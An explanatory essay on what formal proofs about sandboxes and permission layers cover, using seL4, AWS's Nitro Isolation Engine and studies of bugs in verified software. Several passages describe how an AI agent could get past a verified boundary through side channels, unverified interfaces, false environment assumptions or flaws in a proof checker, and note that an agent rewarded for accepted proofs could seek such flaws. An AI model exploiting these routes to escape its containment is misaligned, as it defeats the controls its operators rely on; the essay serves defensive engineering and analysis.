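# What a proof about an AI sandbox or permission layer covers, and what it leaves out

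## What does it mean to prove that a boundary is secure?

A security boundary in computing is a place where one piece of software limits what another can do. Operating systems have needed such boundaries since people began to share a single machine, and AI agents now need them too. An agent is an AI model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment system. Its operators cannot fully predict what it will do, so they use other software to restrict what it can reach.

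That software goes by several names. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment that restricts which files, memory and network connections a program can use. A *wrapper* sits between a program and one of its tools, intercepts each call, and passes it on, changes it or rejects it. A *permission layer* allows or refuses each request according to rules about who may do what. Real products mix all of these. A *verified perimeter* is any such layer for which someone has mathematically proved a property.

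### The reference monitor

People have wanted a boundary small enough to prove correct since the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained why existing operating systems could not keep those users apart. Those systems had 100,000 instructions or more, and so much of that code had unrestricted access to memory that a flaw almost anywhere could give a malicious user control of the whole machine.

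Anderson's remedy was the *reference monitor*. When a running program tries to access data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may access and how (read only, or read and write). Anderson set three conditions. The monitor must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct, which Anderson equated with being provable. You can't tell from the monitor's code alone whether every access goes through it, because that depends on what other routes the rest of the machine offers. Anderson also left physical and communications security outside the model, as matters for existing technology.

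### Model, specification and proof

Suppose Ana has a program on her laptop that she does not trust. She wants it to work with the files in one folder, `/work/public`, without reading any of her private files, so she gives it a file gate, which is a very small reference monitor. The program sends the gate a file path and receives either the file's contents or an error. The gate first simplifies the path. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so `/work/public/../private/tax.txt` becomes `/work/private/tax.txt`. The gate then requests the file from the operating system only if the simplified path begins with `/work/public/`.

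Ana could test the gate by sending it awkward paths and checking the replies. She might find a bad request this way, but she could not try enough paths to show that none exists. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, paths of exactly twenty characters alone.

A proof can cover every request at once, but it applies to a mathematical description of the laptop, called the *formal model*, rather than to the laptop itself. In Ana's model, the disk is a tree of folders, a request is a string of characters, and the gate is a function that takes a request and a tree and gives a reply. The actions and events that the model represents make up the *modeled interface*, and the proof doesn't cover anything else. A *specification* states exactly, in the model's terms, what the gate should do. The *proof* is an argument that the gate's code meets the specification for every request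 and every tree, usually written so that a computer program can check each step.

seL4 shows how much this helps in practice. It is a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls memory and keeps programs apart) with a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified. Its developers report no functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished that proof in 2009. This is the project's own count, but outside researchers got a similar result when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. They spent about six years of processor time looking for bugs, and by early 2011 they had found no case in which its then-current development version compiled a program wrongly. CompCert was the only compiler they tested that had no such errors by then.

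The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every change. Some cover code that the proof leaves out, and others run verified code to check whether the specification describes what the developers meant.

### If A, then G

Every result of this kind has the same form: *if the environment assumptions A hold, the component guarantees G*. An environment assumption is a statement about hardware, software, networks or people that the proof takes as true without proving it. For Ana's gate, with F standing for any folder she might choose, the theorem reads:

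- **A1.** Given a simplified path, the operating system opens the file at the place in the folder tree that the path spells out.
- **A2.** The processor runs the gate's code as written, and no other program changes the gate's memory.
- **G.** Whatever the program requests, any contents that the gate returns come from a file under F.

For the proof, suppose the gate has returned some contents. By A2 it ran its code as written, and that code returns contents only when the simplified path begins with F. By A1 the operating system then opened a file at that path's place in the tree, which is under F. So the contents came from a file under F.

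In logic, "if A then G" is false only when A is true and G is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Ana's theorem is therefore still correct on a laptop where A1 fails. The gate may still work there by luck, but the theorem gives her no reason to expect it to.

Real lists of assumptions are longer. The original seL4 proof (Klein 2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work removed the compiler from the list on some processors by checking the binary code directly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code and the hardware, among other things. It also assumes that any device that can write to memory without going through the processor is either absent or works correctly, because a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. Together with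 the verified code, all of this belongs to the *trusted computing base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for the proved property to hold in the running system.

The proof that secrets do not leak between programs assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers acknowledge that this assumption is false, because the model omits timing channels. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model.

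seL4's developers object to reading such a list as a confession of weakness. Without the proof, a user would have to trust many thousands of lines of code; with it, a handful of specific statements. That seems right, provided somebody then checks the statements. Their own record suggests where to look: over the same years in which the verified code showed no defects, they found small ones in every class of unverified kernel code, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and the boot code.

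The interface needs the same scrutiny. According to *Which code is verified?*, an explanation on the seL4 forum, people list the kernel's entry points by hand, once. Every function that an entry point calls must then have a proof or an explicit assumption, or the whole proof fails. This makes it hard to overlook something inside the boundary, but it doesn't help find ways around the boundary.

### From the software to the world

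G is a statement about the gate. Ana cares about her private files. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in requirements engineering (the study of what a system is for), worked out in the 1990s how a statement of one kind can support the other. Their framework separates three things:

- the *requirement* R, a condition that someone wants to be true in the world;
- the *specification* S, a condition on the events that the machine shares with the world, which the machine can meet by itself;
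- the *domain knowledge* K, which covers, in the wording of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, the environment "as it would be without or in spite of the machine".

The work is complete when K and S together entail R. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives the formula as

K, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that R follows from what stands on its left. The proof about the software establishes S. It cannot establish K, and R follows only from the two together. Zave later put the lesson of the 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", more bluntly: for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

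For Ana, R is that the program reads none of her private files, and S is the guarantee G for the folder `/work/public`. She needs two pieces of domain knowledge:

- **K1.** The program has no route to the disk except through the gate.
- **K2.** All her private files lie outside `/work/public`.

No private file is under `/work/public` (K2), so the gate never returns a private file's contents (S). The program has no other way to get those contents (K1), so R holds.

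In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E for K and insists that R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. This rule helps Ana find missing assumptions. If she catches herself thinking "and of course the backup service would never do that", that assumption belongs on the list.

Jackson also requires a specification to come down to rules such as "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", where the machine controls e and can evaluate c from the history of events it shares with the world. Ana's rule fits: whenever the path leads outside the folder, do not permit a reply with contents. Some wishes cannot be written this way. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors cannot identify who pressed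 what. The gate likewise could not ensure that the program reads Ana's invoices only for honest purposes, because it receives only a path.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), written for students at Waterloo, lists three remedies for a designer when the entailment fails: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the domain knowledge is dangerously easy, because it takes one more line of text and no engineering. A designer can also strengthen it so far that it contradicts the specification. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) points out that K and S must be consistent with each other, or else any inconsistent specification would count as a solution. A contradiction entails every statement, so a designer could then prove that a gate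 is safe even if it hands out every file on the disk.

### Three failures that leave the theorem true

Suppose the program ends up with the contents of `/work/private/tax.txt`. This can happen in at least three ways without any mistake in the proof.

| Failure | What happened | If A then G | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | A backup service gave the program the file | true | true | false |
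| False assumption | A link in the public folder led to the file | true | false | false |
| Specification gap | Ana set the gate to guard the wrong folder | true | true | false |

**Bypass.** Ana's laptop runs a backup service that accepts commands from any program and can copy any file. The program asks the service for a copy of the tax file. The gate receives no request, so every statement about its replies remains true, but K1 fails. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a park with a coin-operated turnstile. "Nobody enters without paying" follows from the turnstile's specification only if nobody can jump over the fence or burrow under it, which can't be established by working on the turnstile. For an agent, the corresponding assumption is *effect exclusivity*, which means that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the modeled interface.

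Assumption A1 can be false, because most file systems allow symbolic links, which redirect the operating system to another place in the tree. Suppose `/work/public/latest` is a link to the tax file. When the program requests it, the path passes the check, and the operating system follows the link and opens the private file. The gate's code runs exactly as the proof describes, but G fails because it depends on A1.

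The standard example in the literature is an Airbus A320 that overran a wet runway in Warsaw after its control system refused the pilot reverse thrust. The system was required to make reverse thrust available exactly when the aircraft was moving on the runway. It checked for pulses from the wheels, on the assumption that an aircraft moves on the runway exactly when its wheels turn. But an aircraft can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* says only that the incident "might have resulted" from this assumption. Whatever caused the accident, the derivation was correct but relied on a false premise.

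Van Lamsweerde recommends testing each premise by negating it and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner switches on. Applied to A1, the same exercise would turn up symbolic links in a few minutes. However, it depends on someone thinking of the right circumstance, and no proof assistant can establish that the search is complete. Godfrey and colleagues make a similar distinction between proving things about a model, which is mathematics, and showing that the model is correct, which is empirical.

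**Specification gap.** In this case Ana has no backup service and no links, and A1, A2, K1 and K2 are all true. But when she set up the gate, she typed `/work` instead of `/work/public`. The gate now guarantees that the program reads only files under `/work`. This is weaker than the guarantee she wanted, because the tax file is under `/work`. The theorem holds for every folder F, so studying the proof more closely could not reveal the mistake. The mistake is in the step from S to R, where a person has to compare a formal statement with what was intended.

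Such gaps also occur in the work of specialists. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had missed in two cryptographic libraries, both partly verified by their developer. Nine were in code that no proof covered. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code, including a wrong constant in a decompression step. Thirteen cases from one developer's libraries are weak evidence of how common each kind is elsewhere, but they show that a machine-checked proof can rely on a wrong specification.

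Kobeissi also compared these libraries with the verified cryptographic code of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and found the same types of failure in both projects but large differences in how openly each documented what its proofs covered. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computing power to customers whose programs may share a physical machine. It has applied proofs to several of its components, including the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps those customers apart. Its proofs are a good comparison for AI sandboxes because AWS also runs the data centers and controls much of the hardware and software around the proved code, so it can do a lot to make A true.

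## What did AWS prove about its isolation layer, and what did it assume?

AWS customers rent *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers, each with its own operating system, memory and processors. A *hypervisor* is the program that creates and runs these machines, which are called its *guests*. The Nitro Isolation Engine isolates guests on the same server from one another. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers that use AWS's own Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

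### A small layer beneath the hypervisor

AWS's Nitro Hypervisor had kept customers apart since 2017, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and its designers had not planned for a proof. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how AWS moved the isolation logic into a separate component written in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors.

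The design follows what John Rushby named the *separation kernel* in 1981. This is a minimal component that divides a machine into compartments and leaves all other decisions to other software. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory each receives and when each runs, but it no longer has direct access to customer data. For any operation that touches a guest's state, it must send the engine a request, called a *hypercall*, which the engine checks before acting.

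Suppose Ana and Ben rent virtual machines on the same server. The processor translates the memory addresses that Ana's programs use into physical addresses in two steps, first with a table that Ana's operating system controls and then with a *Stage Two translation table* that she cannot change. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to researchers, Mulligan (2025) names control of the Stage Two tables as the engine's main means of isolation. If no page (a fixed-size block) of Ben's memory appears in Ana's Stage Two table, her programs have no address that leads to it. So the engine has to reject any request from the hypervisor to give Ana one of Ben's pages.

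The engine also controls access to guests' processor registers and to devices. In the launch announcement, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls it the only component that mediates access to customer data. This is the claim Anderson wanted to make about a reference monitor. It means that a flaw in the much larger hypervisor should no longer be enough to expose Ben's memory. A faulty hypervisor could still stop his machine from running, since it does the scheduling, and AWS does not list availability among the properties it has proved.

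### What AWS proved about the code

AWS wrote its proof in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by June 2026. An Amazon article about Isabelle/HOL reports that an ordinary laptop could check the quarter-million-line version in half an hour. Much of that text consists of specifications, which describe the Graviton5 processor, the hypercalls and the security properties. A person still has to compare those descriptions with the real processor and with what customers want, so more lines do not by themselves mean a stronger result.

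To reason about the code, AWS defined μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust that leaves out features that complicate proofs, such as dynamic dispatch, which postpones the choice of what code to run until the program is running. Each function has a contract with a *precondition* and a *postcondition*. The proof shows that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the function always finishes and the postcondition is then true.

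The method works backwards from what the code needs. Suppose a function adds two numbers and the result must fit in eight bits, so that it can be at most 255. The least restrictive condition under which the addition is safe, its *weakest precondition*, is

x + y ≤ 255.

If the contract requires x ≤ 100 and y ≤ 100, then x + y ≤ 200, and the addition cannot overflow. Applying the same kind of reasoning to every operation in a function shows that the precondition is strong enough for the whole function.

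With these contracts, AWS proved that the code behaves as specified (*functional correctness*), never reads or writes memory incorrectly (*memory safety*), and never stops because of a runtime error.

In an example from Amazon Science, a virtual processor sends the engine a request to switch on that same processor. The processor must already be running to send the request, so the engine returns the error `AlreadyOn`. The specification also requires everything else in the system to stay the same. Without that requirement, a function could return the right error, overwrite a page of Ben's memory and still meet its specification.

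Several of Graviton5's 192 cores may call the engine at once, which complicates the proof. For the security properties, AWS uses a higher-level description that treats each hypercall as one indivisible step, and it proves that the detailed specification matches this description. Real hypercalls take many instructions and can overlap, so this simplification depends on locks that make one core wait for another. According to Mulligan, AWS proved the locks and similar mechanisms correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Amazon Science defers its explanation of how AWS reasons about concurrent code to future posts.

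### Two registers and a secret

Functionally correct code follows its specification, but it can still leak secrets if the specification permits the leak. AWS therefore proved confidentiality separately, as a form of *noninterference*, which means that an observer who could not tell two states apart before a step cannot tell them apart after it.

Amazon Science explains this with a machine that has one public and one private register. The observer sees only the public one. Write a state as (public, private), and take two states, A = (0, 0) and B = (0, 1), which look the same to the observer. Now run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1:

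- A: (0, 0) → (0, 0)
- B: (0, 1) → (1, 1)

The observer now sees 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and can work out the private value. The program leaked that value by branching on it, without copying it anywhere.

With a ~ b for "the observer cannot tell a from b", noninterference requires, for all states a and b:

if a ~ b, then step(a) ~ step(b).

A program that adds 1 to the public register meets this condition because the new public value depends only on the old one. A program that copies the public register into the private one also meets it, because information is allowed to flow towards the secret. If every possible step meets the condition, every sequence of steps does too, because two states that look the same before a step still look the same after it. A proof about single hypercalls can therefore cover a server that runs for months.

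The same reasoning applies when Ben shuts down his virtual machine and page 7 passes to Ana. Two states of the server might differ only in what Ben left on that page. Ana cannot tell them apart while she has no access to the page, but she could if she received it with Ben's data still on it. The page must therefore be blank when she gets it. Amazon Science cites scrubbing guest memory before reuse as an example of this class of property.

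Complete secrecy would be impractical, though. For example, Ana's guest can't get another virtual processor without revealing its request to the hypervisor. AWS's theorem therefore allows what Mulligan calls "permitted flows of declassified information out of a guest", where *declassified* means that the specification permits the information to leave.

On the two-register machine, suppose a program publishes the private value by copying it into the public register. This breaks strict noninterference. A common way to permit the release is to compare only states that agree on the released value, here called d:

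if a ~ b and d(a) = d(b), then step(a) ~ step(b).

States A and B have different private values, so the pair no longer counts as a violation. The observer may learn d but nothing else. The theorem's strength now depends on what d contains. If d were the entire private state, the condition would compare only identical states, and any deterministic program would satisfy it, even one that published everything.

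The confidentiality result also depends on what the observer can see. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a 2026 tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI, describes the result as secrecy "with respect to a definition of an observer". Readers need that definition and the list of permitted releases to know how much AWS has proved about confidentiality.

Integrity is simpler to state. Operations that modify Ana's virtual machine must leave the private state of Ben's unchanged. This only requires comparing Ben's state before and after each operation, with no second imaginary server.

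### Assumptions and coverage

Mulligan says the functional results hold "providing our modelling assumptions are accurate". Saidi gives two examples of these assumptions, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to an AWS white paper for details.

AWS's proof covers the engine's source code, but the processor runs the machine code that the compiler produces from it. A compiler error could therefore introduce a leak that does not exist in the source. The proof assumes that the compiler makes no such error, an assumption that seL4 avoids on some processors.

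The hardware assumption is like Ana's about how her laptop opens files. The proof relies on a specification of Graviton5, and the guarantee could fail if the real processor departed from that specification in some rare case when handling a translation table. AWS generated runnable code from its Isabelle specifications and used it for conformance tests. Such tests can find differences between a specification and what it describes, but they cannot rule them out.

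The proof also leaves out some of the engine's own operations. In December 2025 Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Saidi's announcement six months later limited the verification to the hypercalls for the core life cycle of a virtual machine, which start it, run it and shut it down. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in an abstract for a 2026 conference on theorem proving, give a more detailed list:

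- the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines;
- power management for guests, such as the request that returns `AlreadyOn`;
- various utility hypercalls;
- part of the code that handles aborts, which occur when the processor cannot complete a memory access.

They say the proof will expand to cover the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller (which delivers signals from devices to guests), among other things. Their abstract also contains the phrase "all operations", so the phrase probably never meant every function of the engine. They report about 330,000 lines, as Amazon Science did in June, so the list looks like a fuller description of the June coverage rather than evidence that AWS has added to it since.

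The omission of device management matters because many hardware devices can write to memory directly, a danger that also appears in seL4's list of assumptions. These include devices connected through PCI, a standard interface for hardware such as network and storage cards. Until AWS extends the proof to device management, it must rely on other methods to check that code. Mulligan mentions automated tests and Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively within set limits.

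A gap in coverage can also affect operations that the proof does cover. The argument about sequences works only if every step preserves the property, so Saidi claims isolation for "any sequence of events covered by the verification". If the hundredth event on Ana's server is a device request outside the proof, the theorem does not guarantee isolation after that event unless someone shows separately that the request preserved the property.

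Outsiders have had limited means of checking this. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before AWS launched the engine. In 2025, AWS published AutoCorrode, its general tools for this kind of proof. In June 2026, it said it planned to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties. With that access, reviewers could examine how the proof defines "observer" and "permitted", which matters more than rerunning it.

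### Side channels

Suppose a program on the two-register machine waits for one second if the private register holds 1, and otherwise does nothing. It never changes the public register, so it passes the noninterference test, but an observer with a clock can still learn whether the private register holds 1. A path that leaks information through timing, shared hardware or another physical effect is called a *side channel*.

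AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reply when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who can measure this difference can find a twenty-character password drawn from a 64-character alphabet in at most 20 × 64 = 1,280 guesses, instead of up to 64²⁰.

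Virtual machines can leak information through the processor's caches, small, fast stores of recently used data. If Ana's and Ben's virtual machines share a cache, Ben's activity affects what it holds, and Ana can detect this by timing her own memory accesses, without reading any of Ben's memory. Sison (2026) explained to the seL4 community in *Where are we with Time Protection* that merely accessing memory changes the hidden state of the hardware and so creates timing channels. Researchers working on seL4 therefore treat "time protection" as a separate verification problem.

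AWS's main defense is to avoid sharing. On most types of virtual machine, it reserves physical cores for one customer's machine for as long as that machine is on the server. Two customers then never share the Level 1 and Level 2 caches, which belong to individual cores. There are exceptions:

- Some sizes of virtual machine share part of the larger Level 3 cache.
- Cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the previous machine's traces between turns.
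- The A1 type shares a Level 2 cache between customers.

A customer who does not accept this risk can pay to have a physical server to itself.

These measures predate the engine, and AWS's announcements do not connect them with the proof. Chong and colleagues describe "an expansive definition of observer monitoring system actions", but neither they nor the launch posts mention clocks or caches. Without a definition that includes them, it is safer to assume that the theorem does not cover timing. AWS has proved some timing properties of a library that encrypts internet connections. For the engine, its published argument against side channels is based on the design, in which Ana cannot measure Ben's use of a cache that she does not share with him.

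That is a good argument as long as the cores are allocated correctly, but AWS says the Nitro Hypervisor allocates them. The defense against side channels therefore still appears to depend on the hypervisor, even though the proof removes the need to trust it with Ben's memory.

### A hostile guest

AWS rents machines to people it does not know, so it cannot assume their programs are well behaved. Its isolation claim covers anything a guest does within the verified interface, including deliberate attempts to break out.

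The result is attractive for AI because the theorem applies to an agent in Ana's virtual machine just as it would to any other program. Nobody has to understand the agent's goals or predict its plans. The proof covers every request the agent could make through the verified interface, so being more capable doesn't help it there. Greater capability could help only outside the proof, for example by letting the agent find a compiler error, an unverified hypercall or a timing channel.

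However, the theorem concerns what guests can do to each other. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) summarizes the security claim as "No unauthorized information flow between VMs". Ana's virtual machine has a network connection, which runs through AWS's separate Nitro Cards, and AWS does not claim that what she sends through it is harmless. Her agent could email her tax file to a stranger, delete her company's database or attack a hospital's website. The theorem would still be true, because Ben's memory would remain private and unchanged.

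The passwords and files Ana stores inside the machine are part of her guest's private state, so the engine also protects them from Ben, but not from an agent she runs in the same machine.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, AWS and Ana have different requirements. AWS wants no customer to reach another customer's data through a shared server, and the engine's specification supports that directly. Ana also wants her agent not to harm her or anyone on the internet, which requires more controls and more assumptions. Wilson presents Nitro as protection for AI workloads, but that protection is meant to keep users' data and model weights away from the people who operate the servers. Someone who puts an agent in a sandbox usually worries that the agent will harm people or systems outside it.

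### Why the proof is useful to AWS

The result is useful in practice because the interface is narrow, the property is stable, one company controls the hardware and its deployment, and the harm can be defined at the boundary.

AWS made the interface narrow on purpose. It extracted the part of the hypervisor that controls access to guests and wrote it in a restricted form of Rust, rather than trying to verify the whole hypervisor or everything a cloud service does. Even so, 330,000 lines of models and proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Keeping up with an interface would be much harder if people kept adding unrelated tools to it.

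The isolation property has barely changed since Rushby described separation kernels. Customers still want compartments that cannot read or alter each other, whatever the guest runs. AWS can therefore work for years on one set of theorems and reuse them for every customer. It still has to update the proofs when it adds features, which Saidi says it will do.

AWS's control of the hardware helps it make its assumptions true. Its chip designers, Annapurna Labs, build the hardware of the Nitro Cards, and its own engineers write the firmware, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. AWS also says that the system continuously monitors and verifies hardware and firmware. Employees cannot log in to the servers, and AWS commits contractually to the restrictions on operators in its service terms. If AWS finds that an assumption is false, it can often change the component responsible.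 Its control is limited (it does not own the Rust compiler, for instance), but it is far greater than Ana's control over the operating system and backup service on her laptop.

Finally, the engine can identify a forbidden action without interpreting it. When the hypervisor requests page 7 for Ana, the engine needs only the request and its record of who owns the page, regardless of what the page contains or what Ana would do with it. Rules like this are *boundary properties*, which software can check using the requested action, its arguments and the recorded state, without judging meaning or later consequences. Noninterference is not a boundary property, because it compares two possible states of the server and the engine has access to only one. But AWS can build it from operations that the engine can perform at the time of the request, such as checking who owns a page and scrubbing it before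 reuse. Ana has no comparable set of checks for a rule that her agent may send only harmless emails, because the harm depends on what a message means and what its recipient does with it.

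## Where have verified systems failed?

Outsiders have searched several kinds of verified software for bugs, including a compiler, three distributed systems, a compression library and two cryptographic libraries. Most of the bugs they found were outside what the proofs covered or at the boundary, but some were in the specifications and proofs themselves. AWS has also had failures that a proof of the usual kind would not have prevented, because they involved timing, overload or parts of the system with no published model.

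### A compiler and three distributed systems

CompCert's 2011 result of no wrongly compiled programs in six years of processor time came at the end of a longer test. The testers had built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. They had never seen two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer, so a compiler that disagreed with the rest was almost certainly at fault. Over three years they reported 325 bugs in eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

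CompCert had bugs too. In C, the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` is always true because it compares −1 with either 0 or 1, but CompCert 1.6 produced code that made it false because the compiler mixed up signed and unsigned numbers. Read as an unsigned 32-bit number, −1 is 4,294,967,295, which is greater than 1. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Partly because of these bug reports, CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

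Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the processor. The compiler could produce an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. The description left out this limit, on the assumption that the assembler (the program that turns the compiler's output into machine code) would reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so the omission caused no wrong results.

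One of the testers later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and again found no bugs. But the second million also exposed no bugs in GCC or Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM. Years of testing and repair had made these unverified compilers good enough to pass the same test. CompCert's advantage is that its proof also covers programs nobody has tested.

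*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which together contain about 108,000 lines of code and proof. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even if machines crash or messages arrive late. The researchers read the code, disrupted the network and file system while the servers ran, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

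They found sixteen bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A repeated network packet could make the system carry out a request twice |
| Verified distributed protocols | 0 | |

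Most of the shim bugs were false assumptions like the one that made Ana's file gate fail. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose Ana stores "draft" under a shared heading and then replaces it with "question". Ben reads "question" and stores "answer" under another heading. If the network then delivers Ana's first update again and a server reapplies it, a third user can read Ben's answer but find "draft" where the question should be. Chapar was supposed to prevent this by ensuring that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues built a test case that produced this pattern.

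Verdi had a bug that a hostile user could exploit. Its shim passed requests along as text, separated by line breaks. A client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of the item it requested. The server then treated one request as two, and later requests for one item returned the value of another.

The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems (last row), which is just as important as the bugs they did find. They spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for such bugs. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and when the researchers analyzed known bugs in mature unverified distributed systems, many were at the protocol level. They caution that three prototypes and sixteen bugs are a small sample, and that by focusing on source code and specifications they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted computing base.

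### A verified compression library and its runtime

A more recent test had an AI model on both sides. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files, and proved properties of it in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. One of the main theorems states that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

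*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in the spring of 2026 in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude searched a verified program for vulnerabilities. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent would not give up when it learned the code was verified. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about nineteen hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

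One was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To make room for n bytes of data, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic that starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. A ZIP file can claim that one of its entries is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long. The sum is then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this overflow, and every Lean program that used byte arrays relied on the same function. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April that makes such a request fail with an out-of-memory error.

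The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP files, which no theorem covered. It used the size given in the header without checking it, tried to allocate that much memory, and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the size of the file.

kirancodes.me treats the absence of memory errors as the remarkable result, and it is a good one. How much of it comes from the proofs is less clear. The theorem above covers only compressed data that lean-zip's own `compress` function produced, whereas an attacker, like the fuzzers, would send other things. The agent's own assessment credited Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any program written in the language. The experiment had no unverified Lean program for comparison, so it cannot separate the two effects.

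Lean also had a bug in its *kernel*, the small component that checks every proof. On 28 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar discovered the flaw and showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated flaw in nanoda, an independent checker that people use as a second opinion. The nanoda flaw has also been fixed, and Lean's developers advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to upgrade both Lean and nanoda.

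An honest author is unlikely to stumble on such a flaw in the proof checker. The danger is greater with an agent rewarded only for getting its proof accepted, because it has a reason to look for flaws. Anyone who lets agents write proofs about the agents' own restrictions should therefore treat those proofs as untrusted input.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic code

Kobeissi's study of libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries developed by Cryspen, shows the risk when users cannot tell which code a proof covers. Nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities it describes were in unverified code. One of those nine caused real decryption failures in the software of Signal, a messaging service that uses code from both libraries.

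Two of the nine were safety checks that could never trigger. In hpke-rs, a counter gives each encrypted message a different number, because using a number twice can expose the messages. The code was meant to stop when the counter reached about 2⁹⁶, but it stored the counter in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter returned to zero and the numbers started to repeat. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, explains that this happened silently in deployed builds, whereas a debugging build would have crashed.

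The check in libcrux was in its code for verifying digital signatures. For one set of parameters, the standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if any of its numbers is 130,994 or more in size. The code used a limit of 262,066 instead because it doubled a constant. Numbers in this format cannot exceed 131,072, so the check rejected nothing. The signing code had the right limit, according to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026). An advisory listed by Positive Technologies, *PT-2026-27359 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026), confirms the mistake, which Cryspen fixed in March.

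Kobeissi sorted the thirteen into five types of failure. *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Red Sky Alliance's summary of his paper, describes them roughly as follows. The examples are from his company's posts.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from its model | A fallback routine computed wrong hashes on some Arm machines |
| Code that calls the verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | Verified decryption code reported an error, but the code around it crashed instead of passing the error on |
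| A specification is consistent but omits something users need | Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid one without the key |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a mistake | A loop checked the count from the previous row instead of the current one |
| The specification or the proof is wrong | The definition of multiplication ignored one of the two numbers |

The first type of failure is a false assumption about the environment, and the third is a gap in the specification. In the second and fourth, the proof may be sound, but it covers only part of the program the user relies on.

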